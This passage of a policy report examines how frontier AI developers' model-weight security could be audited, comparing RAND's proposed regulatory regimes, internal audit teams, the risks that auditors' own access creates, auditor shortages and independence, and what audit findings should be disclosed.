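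The conditions also cover only problems that someone anticipated. If a researcher discovers a flaw in the approval software in June, all five conditions still hold, because the version and settings have not changed since March. The auditors would need a sixth condition tied to newly published flaws, and even that would not help against a flaw known only to an attacker.

### RAND's three possible regimes

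Brundage and colleagues mainly envision private organisations as auditors. Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes for AI developers, which differ in who does the testing and how much pressure developers face to comply.

Under the strictest proposal, a new law would create a regulator within the US Commerce Department. It would sort developers by the computing power they used for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs would undergo regular audits and penetration tests by government hackers, for example from the NSA. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOPs would undergo yearly audits, and developers of smaller models would certify themselves. All developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator the results of regular vulnerability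 scans.

A developer that failed would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical fault or 90 days for a moderate one, and would face fines if it missed the deadline. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2 percent of yearly revenue. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach the 2 percent limit, $200 million, after 38 days. The regulator could also halt training or use of a model, which would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

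Computing power is a convenient measure, but it can be misleading. Brundage and colleagues caution against tying rules to one particular use of computing power, since developers increasingly improve models in other ways, such as letting a finished model work longer on each answer. A very capable model that took relatively little computing power to train could therefore get lighter checks than it should.

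The second regime would extend FedRAMP to developers whose models federal agencies use. The developer would choose an accredited outside assessor, and an authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years, with vulnerability scans and audits in between. Major changes to a model would require a reassessment. A developer that failed to fix problems could lose its authorisation and its government business. Developers with no federal customers could ignore the programme.

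This regime would link its tiers to RAND's Security Levels. Models that handle secret intelligence would need the equivalent of SL5. Since there is little experience of reaching that level, the government might find no qualified supplier for its most sensitive work, or be tempted to lower the standard.

In the third regime, developers would set up their own certification body, much as the card brands did. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept outside audits and could lose their certificates. The body would accredit the auditors and publish a register of certified models. Mitch and colleagues expect weaker standards because demanding ones would discourage developers from joining, but they say developers' expertise could help the body choose more cost-effective measures.

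### Auditors inside the company

A developer can also employ people to check its own work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it examines do not control its findings. Banks and listed companies commonly have such teams. AI developers that sign the EU code have a reason to create one, because they must assign responsibility for checking how well they manage serious risks and report the results to the board or a similar body.

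Such a team could examine models, the systems around them (including weight security), or the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues judge that conclusions about systems become outdated more slowly than conclusions about models, where new ways around safeguards appear constantly. They list yearly, twice-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits as options. They also cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three between one yearly audit and the next.

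Internal auditors can test more often than outside auditors and don't have to take secrets out of the company. But the company pays their salaries, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone not independent enough to convince outsiders. An internal team could run monthly tests on the system that stores the model weights, while outside auditors repeat a random selection of those tests and check whether the results match. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which a senior employee leads the audits and brings in outside specialists.

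| Proposal | Who tests | Who would probably pay for the tests | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Independent private auditors, with governments probably involved at AAL-4 | The developer at first; someone else from AAL-3 | The finding lapses or is unfavourable |
| RAND's government regulator | Inspectors and government hackers | Taxpayers | Deadlines, fines, then a halt to operations |
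| RAND's federal authorisation | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer | The developer | Loss of government business |
| RAND's industry body | Accredited outside auditors | The developer or the body's members | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
| Internal audit | Employees, outside specialists or both | The developer | A report to the board |

The payment column for RAND's regimes is partly an inference, because Mitch and colleagues do not say who pays each tester. They note that government hackers already test defence contractors for free, and they expect developers to bear most of the cost of meeting the requirements, whoever does the testing.

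### Auditors as a route for thieves

A thief could bribe, deceive or hack anyone with access to a developer's systems, including auditors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this danger for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. It draws on three workshops and interviews involving 39 experts. Google, which would have to grant such access to its own models, supported the work.

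They rate how much each type of access could contribute to each type of harm. The ratings below are a selection.

| What the outsider can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internal parts, including weights, without changing them | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
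| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even an outsider who can only ask a model questions poses some risk of theft, because they could train an imitation on large numbers of its answers. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are still hypothetical. They studied private evaluators who test what models can do, rather than auditors who test how securely a company stores them.

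Still, there are real cases. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and someone then published the complete weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of the companies' data. The theft of METR's API key, described earlier, shows that attackers can steal login details from AI evaluators too, though that key only gave access to publicly available models.

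Auditors of weight security can avoid the mistake in the LLaMA case because they rarely need the weights. To test whether one employee can copy Model A, they need a dummy file, the permission settings and the activity logs. But they learn where the defences are weak, and an auditor that works for five developers would know the weaknesses of all five. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive information among several auditors and having them work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

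Hurel and colleagues add controls for each stage of an audit:

- **Before access.** The developer checks the auditors' backgrounds and the security of their organisation.
- **During the audit.** Auditors log in with physical security keys, see only what they need, and work in an environment from which they cannot export data. The developer records and reviews their sessions.
- **Afterwards.** Login details expire automatically, someone looks for forgotten accounts, and the auditors destroy their data.

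The developer should test these controls too. For example, it could try an auditor's old login the day after the audit ends, as it would with a former employee's.

Hardware may eventually reduce the need for trust. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which protected areas of Nvidia chips kept each side's secrets from the other during a test. So far this has worked only for small models outside commercial use, and *TEE.fail* describes an attack on such hardware, which is a reason for caution.

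Whether an audit makes theft less likely overall depends on how secure the developer already is. Let r be the yearly chance of theft without an audit, a the extra chance that comes from the auditors' access, and f the share of r that the audit removes by finding faults. The audit reduces the total risk if

f × r > a

Suppose auditors add 0.2 percentage points to a developer's yearly chance of theft. An audit then has to remove 4 percent of the existing risk to offset this if that chance starts at 5 percent, and 40 percent if it starts at 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the comparison suggests that the objection is weak for a developer with ordinary faults, such as open accounts and wrong settings, and much stronger for one close to SL5. A developer close to SL5 has good reason to insist on vetted auditors who work only on its premises.

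A developer could also use security as a pretext for keeping auditors out. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. The two sides could take disputes to independent arbitration.

### The shortage of testers

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. They estimate that METR has about 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. If lawmakers required thorough audits before enough people could do them, auditors might rush the work or hire people without the necessary skills.

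The shortage is less severe for weight security. Penetration testers and security auditors already form a large profession, and Gomez and colleagues think their skills transfer well to auditing an AI developer's systems. There is much less expertise in problems specific to AI, including how to protect weights while a model runs.

There are also few developers to audit. If ten companies each needed a yearly audit by eight people for four months, the work would take 320 person-months, or about 27 people working full-time. Ten audits a year would seem manageable even if each took three times as much work, unlike the tens of thousands of assessments that the Pentagon's programme for contractors would have needed.

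Finding people who can imitate a hostile state is harder because many of them work for governments, so RAND's first regime would use government hackers. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the government could offer developers that volunteer both these tests and help with vetting employees, even if it never creates a regulator.

Rules on independence make the shortage worse, since many of the people who know AI developers' systems best have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct financial stake from leading an audit. Recent employees could still do specific technical tasks under someone else's direction, if the auditors disclosed their interests. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and more training, particularly for academic researchers.

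The 2028 start date gives auditors in Illinois time to hire and train staff. The EU code makes an exception for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators. This avoids requiring the impossible, but it also means a developer may benefit from a shortage of evaluators. A regulator could limit this by keeping a public list of available evaluators and asking the developer which ones it had approached.

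### Developers who choose lenient auditors

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits chooses and pays it, as with card-industry scanning vendors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, payment that does not depend on the result, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They concede that these measures are not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

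A separate body could inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. To compare how strict auditors are, it could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, or give several auditors the same replica of a system that stores model weights, with security flaws planted in it. A test of payment card industry scanners used an online shop with planted flaws in this way and found that some scanners were lenient.

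Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding. They recommend further research instead of choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work.

Insurers have a financial interest in accurate audits only for losses they would have to cover. If thieves used a stolen model to harm strangers who could not successfully sue the developer, its insurer might pay nothing and would have little reason to demand strict security. A levy fits weight theft better because it does not depend on who bears the loss. A levy of 0.01 percent on a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would raise $2 million, which could cover an AAL-2 audit at the proposal's lower estimate. The body that collected the money would also have to choose the auditor, or the developer would keep most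 of its influence over the auditor.

### What auditors should publish

A detailed report of a weakness in the limits on outbound data would be as useful to a thief as to the engineers who have to fix it. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, so auditors have to protect their findings even if they don't plan to publish them.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, its relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary is fair. METR has done something similar with a safety report. It read the complete version and commented publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

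An auditor can describe a fault more freely after the developer has fixed it, if the same weakness does not exist elsewhere. Disclosure is riskiest when the developer has not fixed the fault. In RAND's first regime, the regulator could publish the name of a noncompliant developer and the nature of the violation. That would put pressure on the developer, but attackers would also learn which company to try first and where to look. The regulator could avoid this by fining the developer immediately and publishing the details only after the developer had fixed the fault or moved the weights to a safer store.

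The same regime includes a yearly public report on common weaknesses that leaves out companies' names. Because there are so few leading developers, readers might still guess which company a finding concerns, so the regulator would have to keep the descriptions general. A public notice about the Model A claim could state that auditors tested the claim at AAL-3 on 1 March, that their finding lapsed on 10 May after a change to the systems, and that they restored it on 24 May. Customers could then judge how current the evidence is, and a thief would learn little about how to get in.
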